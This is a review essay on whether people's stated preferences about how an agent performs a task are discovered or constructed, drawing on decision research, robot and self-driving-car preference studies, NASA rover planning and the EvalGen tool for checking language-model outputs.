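# How people's stated preferences about procedure change after they watch an agent act

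## Stated preferences about how a task is done, and where they come from

A procedural preference is a wish about how a person or machine carries out a task, including the order of steps, the style, the tools, the speed, and when to stop and ask. If someone tells an AI agent to "restock the kitchen for under $80, and ask me before every purchase," the first part describes a result and the second states a procedural preference. People state such preferences to household robots, recommender systems and software agents, and often change them after watching the system work. For example, after approving dish soap, batteries and sponges, the same shopper might tell the agent to ask only about items over $30.

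The new statement might be better information about the shopper than the old one, or only more recent. Both are stated preferences, meaning what a person says, selects or configures when asked, as distinct from what their behaviour suggests. Both came from elicitation, which is any method of getting a person to express a preference, such as a question, a rating or a comparison. Psychologists and economists have argued for half a century about whether elicitation reveals existing preferences or helps create them. Most of their evidence concerns consumer goods and gambles, not how a task is done, so applying it to the shopper is an extrapolation.

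### Choosing the action and tuning it

Robotics research makes a distinction that the older literature lacks. In *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*, Canal, Alenyà and Torras separate decision-making preferences, which help a robot choose among actions that all lead to the goal, from configuration preferences, which set how the robot performs the chosen action. One of their examples is a robot that fits shoes. It can insert the shoe in three ways and release it in two, and it can tell the person beforehand or proceed without notice. Preferences about which insertion to use and whether to give notice are decision-making preferences, while those about speed, force, distance from the body and how long a foot has to stay in the air are configuration preferences.

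"Ask me before every purchase" is a decision-making preference because it adds a question to the sequence of actions. In the taxonomy it comes closest to "information obtaining", which covers whether the robot should ask about what it doesn't know or infer it from other sources. The question's formality and level of detail would count as configuration. The difference between the two kinds of preference probably affects what people can learn by watching. Anyone knows beforehand what a confirmation question is like, though perhaps not what it is like to get forty a week, but few people can say how hard a robot should push on a shoe before it has done so.

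In Canal and colleagues' taxonomy, preferences can also have conditions. Their fictional user, an 80-year-old called Aunt Mery, can hold her foot up for thirty seconds when she is alone and for a minute when a family member is helping. Her preference for slow feeding in the morning overrides her general preference for medium speed. So a person who seems to have revised a preference may only have added a condition they took for granted at the start. Their work does not establish how often this happens, because they based the taxonomy on experience, intuition and comments from care providers and potential users, and did not test whether people stand by what they say.

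### Three explanations for a changed statement

If the shopper really has changed her answer, and no unspoken condition explains the change, she may have discovered a preference. A discovered preference is a stable liking that a person already had but could not report until experience revealed it. On this explanation, she never minded small purchases going through without her, but had never been in a position to notice.

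She may instead have formed the new answer on Thursday. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked for it, from whatever cues are available, such as irritation at the last prompt, the wording of the settings page, or a box that already had "$30" in it. Or the agent may have influenced her, meaning that its behaviour changed what she wants.

These explanations predict different results on a later test. If she discovered the preference, she should give the same answer next month and to a differently worded question, and more watching should not change it. If she constructed it, her answer should change with the wording of the question and drift back once the occasion has passed. If the agent influenced her, her answer should lean toward whatever this agent happened to do, and watching a different agent would have led her to a different answer. Influence may fade or last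 for years, so stability over time cannot by itself distinguish a discovered preference from an acquired one. Researchers need designs that vary what people see, and they also need to rule out careless answers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The case for construction began with gambles. In one study, on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered players pairs of bets. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of the research, gives this pair, with chips worth 25 cents each:

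- The P bet has 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- The $ bet has 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

The P bet is worth (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 = 9 chips on average, and the $ bet is worth the same, (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9. Each player first chose one of the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they put the higher price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% put the higher price on the $ bet, which they had turned down.

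This pattern is called a preference reversal. Slovic traces it to how people work out each kind of answer. When people set a price, they start from the amount to win, here 79 chips, and adjust downward for the poor odds, usually not far enough. When they choose, they pay more attention to the odds.

The reversal conflicts with standard economic theory. A person prefers the high-probability bet, H, to the long shot, L, but sets a selling price for L, C(L), that is higher than the price for H, C(H). If a selling price measured what a bet was worth to its owner, the owner would be indifferent between H and C(H), and between L and C(L), and would therefore prefer the smaller sum of money to the larger. Either preferences are circular, or choosing and pricing do not measure the same thing. The assumption that they do is called procedure invariance. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested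 the two explanations by adding a fixed cash amount that lay between a person's two prices and asking for choices among all three options. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and the main cause was overpricing of the long shot, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the patterns.

Economists objected to this finding. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to discredit the result. The reversals persisted in those experiments, and also when payoffs were larger and cash was laid out on the desk. Researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That qualifies the finding, though few settings pages offer these conditions.

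Preference reversals also occur outside gambling. In a highway safety problem, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed that the more important attribute gets more weight in a choice, where people look for a good reason, than in a matching task, where they have to trade quantities. By analogy, a shopper who picks between "agent checks with me" and "agent decides alone" has a good reason to pick checking. If she were asked instead how many interruptions a day she would accept to avoid one bad purchase a month, her answer could imply that she prefers the agent to decide alone.

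Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, rather than merely revealing them. He was describing choices among options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Drawing on work with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein on valuing the environment, he also argued that whoever designs the questions acts less like an archaeologist uncovering what is there than like an architect, and ought to build something defensible. A person's instructions to an agent they have never used seem to fit his description well enough.

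### How long a constructed preference lasts

If people construct a preference while making a decision, it should weaken afterwards. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested this with imaginary job offers. In their first experiment, 28 students rated features such as a private office, a cubicle, a short commute and a long one. They then chose between a job with the private office and short commute and a job with better pay and more vacation. They rated the features again immediately and a week later. The immediate ratings had shifted to favour the chosen job, but after a week the desirability ratings no longer differed significantly from the original ones.

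A second experiment, with 82 students and a second pair of jobs, used a shorter wait. Ratings were combined and averaged so that a higher number meant a stronger preference for one job. For the new pair, the average rose from 0.84 before the choice to 1.56 at the choice, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later. Ratings returned to baseline within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. They did not in the group that took the better-paid job in the first pair, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

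The title slightly overstates the result. Students also rated how much weight each feature deserved, on a scale from 0 to 8. The weight they gave to the chosen job's drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.57 when they chose, and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. The shifts also strengthened leanings people already had, and nobody's preferences reversed. Still, the general finding recurs over a longer interval in *The Elasticity of Preferences*, where participants repeated the same choice after six to eight weeks. Their preferences had returned to near their original levels in between, then shifted again to support whichever option they chose the second time.

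Other evidence points to longer effects. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* is about decoys, options that are clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than its rival. A decoy draws people toward the option that beats it, and in two experiments this effect carried over into a later choice, apparently because people had learned from the decoy how much weight to give each attribute. Simon and colleagues themselves expected constructed preferences to last when the attributes are new to the person or when the decision keeps coming back, as when a car owner regrets the purchase at every visit to the gas pump. A rule about purchases comes back with every purchase, so the shopper's new answer may not fade in a quarter of an hour.

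### The case for discovery

Plott, whose attempt to discredit reversals had confirmed them, later named the rival view the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) explains that, under this hypothesis, each person has coherent preferences, but their decisions do not always show them. Biases can interfere when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, people arrive at considered choices that reflect their stable preferences. The market experiments that eliminated reversals seem to support this view, since they provided the repetition and feedback it requires.

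Kahneman objected that Plott's strategy keeps the rational model wherever it works and uses psychology only to explain the failures. He compared this to a vision scientist studying illusions and assuming that accurate sight needs no explanation. Accurate sight does need explaining, and errors help explain it. For example, people overestimate distances in fog because blur is one of the cues they use to judge distance. The data were also a problem for Plott's strategy. Sugden and his colleagues ran tests in which participants repeated a task with money at stake, sometimes in a market, and their violations of expected utility theory often persisted. Sugden acknowledges that he is a party to the dispute.

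These results count against the strong form of the hypothesis, that people have coherent preferences across the board. They count much less against the modest idea that someone can find out that she dislikes confirmation prompts. Kahneman ended up close to the modest idea. In a 2015 email exchange that Sugden reproduces, he held that people often sense which of their conflicting answers fits them better, usually the one they give when they are calm or when the question takes a broad view. His example was whether people would buy a theatre ticket after losing the first one, and whether they would buy one after losing the same sum in cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often declined to buy, then changed their minds when asked about the lost cash. People who were asked in the other order said they would buy and stuck to it. Kahneman called these observations informal, and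 he thought that for some questions people don't feel that either answer fits them better. Sugden doubts that there is a "true self" to consult.

### Does experience reveal or construct?

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson (2007) did not deny that context shapes preferences, but argued that much of the evidence reflects a narrower problem, which is that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Some of the best-known demonstrations also used rather unusual tasks. He thought people also have inherent preferences, which can make them receptive or unreceptive to things that may not exist yet. These preferences matter most when people have little to compare an object with, and above all when they experience the object itself. If he is right, someone who has watched an agent for a week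 should report her own preferences more accurately than someone filling in a form.

Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, replied that theories of construction had never ruled out stable preferences, that Simonson's notion of "inherent" was unclear, and that construction can affect how good an experience feels as well as how good people expect it to be. The last objection matters most when people watch an agent, because a demonstration has a built-in order, pace and comparison. If these shape the experience as it happens, experience cannot be the neutral check that Simonson needs.

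Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, took up a position between the two camps. They read inherent preferences as dispositions toward general qualities such as comfort or speed, which context then turns into a liking for a particular product. An earlier model by Tversky and Simonson gives the idea a simple form:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here x is an option and S is the set of options on offer. The term v(x) is the option's value to the person regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is the value the other options add or take away, and θ is the weight on that effect. The shopper might have a lasting wish for control over her money, which belongs in v, while the "$30" comes largely from the other thresholds on the menu, whose influence belongs in g. On this reading, she can discover one part of her preference while constructing another. Kivetz and colleagues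 admitted, though, that it was difficult to test which source a particular choice came from.

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson give a more concrete account of this mixture. They propose that people answer a preference question by retrieving past reactions to similar things, so they neither start from nothing nor read from a fixed list. What they retrieve depends on what they ask themselves first. Someone selling a house recalls its good features before its faults, a buyer may do the opposite, and in each case the early memories make the later ones harder to recall. Retrieval also changes which memories are available for later answers. In one line of research, asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. So even Monday's question, asked before the shopper had seen anything, may have affected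 Thursday's answer.

### Which kinds of experience make preferences stable

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, took the view that both camps are right some of the time, because people construct preferences when a domain is new to them and settle into stable ones later. They wanted to know what kind of experience makes preferences stable. The first of their three studies used unpleasant noises because they needed a domain in which participants had no existing preferences. Each sound had a loudness, a duration and a number of points, and the points determined most of the participant's pay.

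The 84 participants began with 20 trials in one of four conditions. The information group only read descriptions of the sounds. The trial group read the descriptions and heard the sounds. The easy-choice group picked between two sounds and heard the one they picked, but one sound in each pair was clearly worse, offering fewer points for the same noise. The hard-choice group did the same with pairs that required a trade-off. Everyone then compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs, marked how sure they were of each choice, heard the sound they had chosen, and finally divided 100 points among the ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever someone later gave the sound they had chosen fewer points than the one they had rejected.

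They report that hard choices stabilised preferences fastest, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. None of the planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in total violations, so the evidence comes from the trends within groups. Over the 45 choices, violations showed no significant decline in the hard-choice group but fell in the other three groups (in the trial group, from a rate of .35 to .21). This fits the idea that participants in the hard-choice group had already settled their preferences beforehand.

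The result on confidence is clearer and more troubling. The easy-choice group felt surest of its preferences and the hard-choice group least sure, although Hoeffler and Ariely found that the hard-choice group was more consistent. Easy decisions seem to have convinced people that they knew what they wanted, and this confidence was hard to shift even when difficult choices followed. A shopper who has only watched an agent buy dish soap might say confidently that it never needs to ask.

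Watching an agent also resembles the trial condition more than the hard-choice condition, because the watcher gets the experience without making the decision. Hearing the sounds made later choices quicker, but it did not significantly reduce total violations compared with reading about the sounds.

The second study tested the effect of making a single choice. The 182 participants saw two products from each of five familiar categories, including computers and bicycles. Half chose one product from each pair, and half only read the descriptions. All of them then rated how important each attribute was and drew an interval around the rating to show how confident they were. They did this again after a third product was added to each pair. Confidence was somewhat higher among those who had chosen, but it rose between the two ratings mainly among those who had not. The effects are weak. The published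 p-values match one-sided tests, and a two-sided test of the key interaction would give a p-value of about .10. Participants were also estimating what the average student would care about, rather than reporting their own preferences.

In the third study, 39 participants made 12 choices among sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens, this time for themselves. They became quicker and more confident, and the share of choices that violated their own ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. The starting rate was only slightly better than chance, since picking at random would violate the ratings about two-thirds of the time. Part of the improvement may also come from timing, because the later choices were made closer to the final ratings. Together, the three studies make it plausible that facing real trade-offs makes preferences more stable, and they give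 fairly strong evidence that feeling certain is a poor sign of a stable preference.

Hoeffler and Ariely noted that they had studied only one way in which preferences develop. In their experiments, people homed in on a trade-off that suited them. The trade-off people consider best can also change. Many beer drinkers, for example, begin with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. A taste acquired this way could pass every later test of stability even though the drinker did not have it at first.

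## Seeing one's own rules and demonstrations carried out

People can change an instruction within minutes of seeing its drawbacks. For example, keeping a robot out of one corridor may lengthen every trip across the building, which few people could work out in advance. Instructions given by demonstration have a similar problem, because drivers have never experienced their own driving as a passenger.

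People learn something when an agent carries out their instructions, but it is hard to tell whether their preferences have changed or only their knowledge of the consequences.

### Drawing traffic rules for a transport robot

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a robot that carries materials around a simulated factory. Participants drew the rules on a map, where they could mark one-way and two-way roads, areas for the robot to avoid, and areas where it had to slow down. Each person drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21. Together, a person's rules formed a specification, meaning the rules, examples, weights or instructions that tell an agent what to do and how.

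The software then plotted the route the robot would take on a trip if it obeyed every rule, and showed an alternative beside it. The alternative typically saved time by breaking a rule or by leaving the roads the participant had drawn. The screen gave the duration of both routes, listed the rules each one broke and highlighted those rules on the map. The participant picked a route, and the next alternative for that trip was compared with it. Each session had at most 20 of these comparisons.

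Participants saw lines on a map with a time attached, rather than a moving robot. Reading "100 seconds" may not feel much like waiting 100 seconds, and the experiment tests only the effect of learning the consequences without experiencing them.

In a final phase, participants steered the simulated robot by remote control and could obey their own rules or break them. Their routes would have been a useful check on their earlier answers, since someone who respects a no-go area while steering presumably wants that rule followed. Wilde and colleagues do not report the routes, but they do report that participants rated their own specifications at between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, on average, after each of the three phases.

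### The price of a rule in seconds

The software represents each rule as a weight, w, which is the most extra time in seconds that the user would accept to avoid breaking it. Suppose the lawful route takes 100 seconds and a shortcut that breaks one rule takes 70. With the weight added, the shortcut counts as 70 + w seconds. If the user chooses the shortcut, then 70 + w ≤ 100, so w is at most 30, whereas choosing the lawful route implies that w is at least 30.

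In general, a path P has the cost

C(P) = t(P) + φ₁(P)w₁ + φ₂(P)w₂ + …

where t(P) is the travel time, w₁ is the price of rule 1, and φ₁(P) counts the stretches of the map on which the path breaks that rule. If the 70-second shortcut crosses three stretches of an avoidance area, choosing it puts the price at no more than 10 seconds per stretch. Roads work the other way round. Driving along one in the right direction earns a discount, so a path can also become less attractive by leaving the road.

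Each answer rules out some of the values, in seconds, that the user might place on the rule. Suppose the same user sees a second trip, where the lawful route takes 60 seconds and breaking the same rule cuts it to 45, and this time chooses to obey. The value now lies between 15 and 30 seconds. If no other trip offers a saving in that range, more questions are unnecessary, because every value between 15 and 30 produces the same routes. If the software reaches its limit of 20 comparisons while such trips remain, it assumes the highest value that fits the answers, here 30 seconds. On a third trip where the shortcut saves 20 seconds, the robot would therefore obey the rule, even though the user was never asked about that trip and might value the rule at only 18 seconds.

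To choose each comparison, the software randomly samples five trips. For each trip, it looks for a new route using the lowest penalties that still fit the user's answers. It then shows the trip on which the new route would save the most time. The most tempting new routes therefore tend to come early, and later pairs of routes look more alike.

A refusal is less informative when a shortcut breaks two rules at once, because the software learns only that keeping both rules is worth at least 30 seconds to the user. Some participants said they would have let the robot break a minor rule but turned down the route because it also broke a major one. Others were frustrated at having to choose between two bad options. Wilde and colleagues suggest asking people which feature of the routes mattered most to their choice, though this would make each comparison more work.

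### Did the rule-writers change their minds?

All but one of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. On average, they accepted the alternative in 44% of comparisons and moved away from the original route on 62% of the trips they saw. Under the original rules, trips took 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules. After the comparisons, they took 1.55 times as long, an improvement of 14%. The specifications also became more alike in their effect on travel time, as the standard deviation of this ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22.

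Wilde and colleagues conclude that people do not know what drawbacks their rules will have. Experience seems to help. People who drew more rules tended to accept more alternatives (a correlation of 0.51), but this pattern disappeared among the ten participants who had used the system once before. Those ten also saved less time through the comparisons, apparently because they had drawn their rules more carefully. However, the group was small and not randomly assigned.

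People can learn a rule's drawbacks without changing their minds about it. The software initially treated every rule as unbreakable, setting penalties so high that no shortcut could outweigh them, although participants had not asked for this. The instructions described avoidance areas as places where robot traffic was "undesired" and one-way roads as discouraging travel in the wrong direction. Only speed limits were described as "required". A participant who drew an avoidance area and later allowed a shortcut through it to save 30 seconds may not have changed their mind, because they could not indicate how much they minded such traffic until they made the comparison.

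Participants' answers could also loosen an avoidance area or a speed limit but never tighten one, because the assumed penalty stayed at its maximum when a participant refused a shortcut. They had no way to add a rule after seeing a route they disliked. Almost half of the participants said they wanted to change their specifications during the comparisons, which suggests that the accepted shortcuts captured only part of what they had learned. For roads, the published formula has a different bias. Taken literally, it gives each road the smallest discount that fits the answers, so part of the 14% may come from a default setting rather than participants' choices.

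The convergence between users is even weaker evidence. Everyone worked on the same map, the software kept offering the largest savings it could find, and no set of rules was likely to push the ratio much below 1, so people with slow specifications could lower their ratio the most. Wilde and colleagues support their claim that these people benefited most with a correlation of −0.88 between the initial ratio and the change in it. But when the standard deviation falls from 0.43 to 0.22, that correlation cannot be weaker than −√(1 − (0.22/0.43)²), or about −0.86, whatever the participants choose, so it adds almost nothing to the fact that the spread shrank.

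However, the differences between users did not shrink significantly on a second measure, which captures how much freedom of movement the rules leave the robot. The average rose from 0.881 to 0.914 of the value for a map without rules, so the robot became faster and a little less predictable. Some participants may have drawn their roads because they wanted a predictable robot.

Some answers may not have come from a settled set of values, measured in seconds. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no such set could fit. They may have been careless or formed their preferences as they went along, or their real preferences may not take the form of values that add up. The software also inferred the values from choices alone. Slovic's gamblers ranked bets one way when choosing between them and another way when pricing them, so participants asked to state the values directly might have given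 quite different figures.

The experiment is good evidence that a first draft of rules misstates people's priorities, but much weaker evidence that seeing the routes changed those priorities. No group reconsidered its rules without seeing any routes, and nobody repeated the comparisons a week later.

### Riding with oneself at the wheel

Instead of writing rules, a person can demonstrate what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, software searches for a reward function, which scores each behaviour or outcome, that gives the demonstrated behaviour the highest score. Developers who use this technique to set a car's driving style usually assume that people want the car to match their own driving.

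Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption with 15 students. The students first drove a simulator along a 9.6-mile course with 14 driving tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. On a later day they rode through some of the same tasks as passengers, in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without being told, their own. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the recordings, because people in pilot sessions had recognised their own driving by quirks such as an over-tight brake.

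On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to their own driving, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student, riding in a replay of their own lane change, objected that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

The main result is weaker than it sounds. The significance test counts each student's ratings on the four tasks as separate observations, so it treats data from 15 people as if it came from about 60. When the tasks were tested separately, only two of the four showed a significant difference. On one of the other two, the average choice was bolder than the students' own driving, partly because several of them already kept larger gaps than the "defensive" car. Nine students preferred another style to their own on at least one task,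 but six never did. The students could choose only among four styles, so the experiment doesn't show how they would ideally like to travel.

The finding about mistaken identity is also ambiguous, because students rated how much they liked a ride and how closely it resembled their driving in the same interview. They may have liked a ride because it seemed familiar, or decided it was theirs because they liked it.

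Even so, the study exposes a problem for learning from demonstrations. A driver might follow other cars at a distance of one second, but want two seconds when she is a passenger with no brake pedal. Software that learns from her driving will look for a reward function that makes one second the best compromise between getting there quickly and keeping clear of the car in front. Another hundred hours of her driving would only make the software more certain about one second, because her demonstrations accurately record how she drives but not how she wants to be driven.

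Asking her might not help much either. If she says "drive like me", she means the way she thinks she drives, and she may be wrong about that. Her reaction to an actual ride is better evidence, although it reflects only one occasion and a limited set of alternatives. This problem differs from that of demonstrators who are still learning what they want, since she may know exactly what she likes as a driver and as a passenger.

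### Newer studies of driving style

A larger experiment supports the basic result. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, put 42 people in a moving simulator on a winding rural road and secretly recorded their steering. Ten dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 then rode through the same road in clear weather and in rain, with four kinds of steering:

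| Steering style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Comfort (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, with gentle movements and extra room for oncoming trucks | 8.34 | 8.40 |
| Fixed to the centre of the lane | 7.94 | 7.92 |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 6.96 | 7.06 |
| Sporty, with more corner-cutting | 5.73 | 5.80 |

Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay as their own, and 23% saw no resemblance. The passive style did better than the replay on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant.

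The replay was at a disadvantage, however, because half of the participants had never used a driving simulator. Their recordings probably contained wobbles and late corrections that passengers would dislike, while a competent controller steered the passive car. The apparent preference for caution may therefore be partly a preference for smooth steering. Haselberger and colleagues also describe the earlier literature as inconclusive, with some studies finding that people do prefer their own style.

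Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive a simulated motorway and then ride in an automated car, where they could adjust the driving style on a screen and feel the effect immediately. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the centre of the lane and left larger gaps. An automated controller holds its lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings, so the speed and gaps are better evidence of preference than the smoothness.

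Shah and colleagues go further and describe the preferred style as often "inversely related" to the person's own driving, because most of their similarity scores were negative. That would mean bold drivers chose cautious driving styles for the car. But if the researchers standardised the manual and automated data together, the scores could be negative simply because people generally chose a more cautious style than their own, even if the boldest drivers still chose the boldest styles.

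Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) describes a survey in which Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drove and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did, though those who already trusted the technology wanted it to match their own driving. The general preference for caution therefore seems to exist before any ride, and people may hold it partly because the technology is unproven. Riding in the car probably has more effect on specific preferences, such as how large a gap is large enough.

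Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2024), in *Personalizing automated driving speed to enhance user experience and performance*, found that 52 people were more comfortable in an automated car that drove at their own speed than in one that drove 20 km/h faster. This result fits either view, despite appearing to be a counterexample, because they did not offer a slower car.

People also know some features of their own behavior better than others. In *Self-perception versus objective driving behavior*, a study of 62 drivers on real roads, people's descriptions of their own style agreed mainly with measurements of acceleration and of how abruptly it changed. The descriptions did not accurately reflect details such as how much people cut corners. Someone might therefore be able to say in advance how quickly a car should accelerate from a stop, but need to ride in it to find out what position it should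 take in a bend.

Engineers have only partly taken these results into account. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for adjusting an automated car's aggressiveness on a continuous scale, is still based on the premise that users expect a car to drive much as they do. The scale could work equally well for passengers who want the car to drive more gently than they do, provided that it is set from their reactions as passengers and not from their own driving.

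Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, combine the two sources in a more promising way. Their software learns from a passenger's comparisons between rides, and uses recordings of human driving only to decide which styles are worth trying. In a simulation, the software found a good style faster than it did from comparisons alone, and proposed fewer unsuitable ones. The approach still needs a trial with human passengers.

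### When people recognise what they asked for

An experiment by Canal, Torras and Alenyà, who also created the taxonomy of robot preferences, suggests that people can say useful things about procedure before they see it, though the driving studies might imply otherwise. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021), robot arms fed 30 volunteers with an empty spoon, put a shoe on them and helped them into a sleeved garment. Before each task, participants chose the robot's speed (slow, intermediate or quick) and how often it should speak (never, sometimes or always). They also answered one question specific to the task, such as how close the feeding robot should come. None of them had seen the robot do the task before.

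The robot then performed each task twice. For two of the three tasks, one run followed the participant's choices and the other followed deliberately different ones. For the remaining task, a control, neither run used the participant's choices. Participants said which run had followed their preferences, or that they were not sure. They were right 72% of the time: 67% for feeding, 80% for the shoe and 70% for the garment. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have given 33%.

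The control runs make the result a little less impressive. Going by the published percentages, participants picked the correct run in 47 of the 60 cases where there was one. In the 30 control cases, only 18 answers were correct, so 12 participants thought they recognised their preferences in a run that didn't follow them. Some later explained that they had expected one of the two runs to be theirs, although the researchers had told them it might not be.

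Participants also found the robot more pleasant when it followed their choices, with an average of 4.02 out of 5 compared with 3.27 in the control cases. But they were rating the statement that the interaction was more pleasant "when it was using the preferences", which had no clear meaning in a control case. Canal and colleagues note that people tended to give low or neutral answers there, so the gap between the averages may reflect confusion about the question as well as enjoyment.

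The experiment also didn't ask participants whether they would choose the same settings again, so someone could correctly identify the "quick" run and still wish they had asked for "slow". It does show that people can predict roughly what a broad setting will look like. "Slow" and "never speak" have ordinary meanings that carry over to a robot arm. The evidence for learning by watching is strongest for things that have no such everyday meaning, such as the exact gap to the car ahead or the total delay caused by 21 traffic rules.

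The two robot systems also differed in how strictly they treated preferences at the start. Canal and colleagues' planning software treated them as soft, so it could override one by accepting a penalty. A robot told never to speak might still announce that it would hold the spoon still and wait. The factory software began with hard rules and needed up to 20 comparisons to soften them. Some of the "revision" a system records will therefore depend on how strictly it interprets the first statement.

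### Working out goals by looking at plans

Participants in all these experiments had a clear task from the start, but *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) describes a setting without even that. During the first year of NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission, scientists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. Geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists together wanted more measurements than the rover's time, energy and data storage allowed. The measurements also required conflicting conditions. For example, a good photograph needs sunlight, while an infrared spectrometer needs to be cold and dark.

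Automated planning usually takes a list of goals and preferences and returns a plan. Smith, who worked at NASA, argues that this starts too late. At the start of a meeting, the scientists did not know what was achievable, the relative value of each goal, or what they preferred. They worked these things out by proposing and examining options, and only then gave their goals to the specialist who built the detailed plan with planning software. He proposes using the software in the meeting, where it could show several substantially different plans while the scientists were still deciding what they wanted.

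He expects direct questions about preferences to be slow and annoying, partly because the scientists may be unaware of some preferences or of what they imply. A plan gives them something to react to. They more often pick out parts to keep and then add a condition than choose one whole plan over another, which they rarely do. For instance, they may say that one activity has to finish before 4 pm, or that two others should both go ahead only if there is energy to spare.

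They also need to know why a plan looks the way it does. If a scientist asks about moving an activity to 4 pm, a useful answer might be that three later activities would slip and a certain rock would no longer be in direct sunlight for its photograph. Like the travel times in the factory, this answer shows the drawbacks of a preference about procedure before anyone commits to it, but it also identifies the particular goal that would be sacrificed. *Preference Elicitation and Explanation in Iterative Planning* (2019) later proposed combining elicitation, planning and explanation in a single loop for teams that share resources.

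Smith argues from practice, without a comparison group or a count of how often objectives changed. The account concerns a group, which makes the changes harder to interpret. A geologist who drops a measurement after seeing the plan may have learned that it uses too much energy, or may have lost the argument with the atmospheric scientists. The scientists' preferences also depended on the rover's state and the latest discoveries, so some changes from one night to the next were responses to new circumstances.

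The rover scientists, however, could respond to a plan with a requirement that nobody had mentioned before, whereas the factory software could only reduce the weight of rules that people had already drawn. A system that offers only trade-offs between existing rules will miss criteria drift, the change in a person's standards for judging outputs that comes from judging them.

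## Finding new requirements by judging an agent's work

Software engineers dealt with criteria drift decades before it had a name. In *Spiral Development*, Barry Boehm (2000) wrote that when developers ask users what screen layout they want for a new decision-support system, users generally reply, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it." He advised building a prototype, a rough working version that people can try, while the requirements are still open.

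Boehm's main example is an information system that the contractor TRW agreed to build in the early 1980s for a government organisation with more than a thousand users. Relying largely on user surveys, the two sides wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After 2,000 pages of requirements had been written, TRW's architects found that this would take more than 25 minicomputers and cost nearly $100 million. A prototype then showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90% of the time, and a four-second system would cost $30 million.

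Response time is a matter of procedure, and these users could feel a four-second wait, whereas the people in the factory experiment only read travel times off a screen. But these users may not have changed their minds. The surveys probably recorded what people would like, while the prototype showed what they would put up with, and someone can be satisfied with a four-second wait and still prefer a one-second wait.

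The TRW users also relaxed a requirement rather than gaining one. It is harder to explain how people come to want something they had never thought of. In the closest studies of this, people judge text written by language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

A company that runs thousands of documents through a language model can't have someone read every output, so its developers write automatic checks. They then need to know whether the checks agree with their own judgement. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen to help with both jobs. It works in four steps:

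1. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, reads the developer's instructions for the task and proposes yes-or-no criteria, such as "contains no hashtags". The developer edits or deletes these and adds others. Developers who prefer to start from examples can grade at least five outputs first.
2. GPT-4 writes candidate checks for each criterion. Some are short programs, and others are instructions to a language model that acts as the grader.
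3. While the candidates run, the developer marks outputs as good or bad and can add a note on what is wrong with a bad one. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the candidate checks suggest are bad and outputs that look fine.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades. A report card then shows how well the chosen checks agree with the developer.

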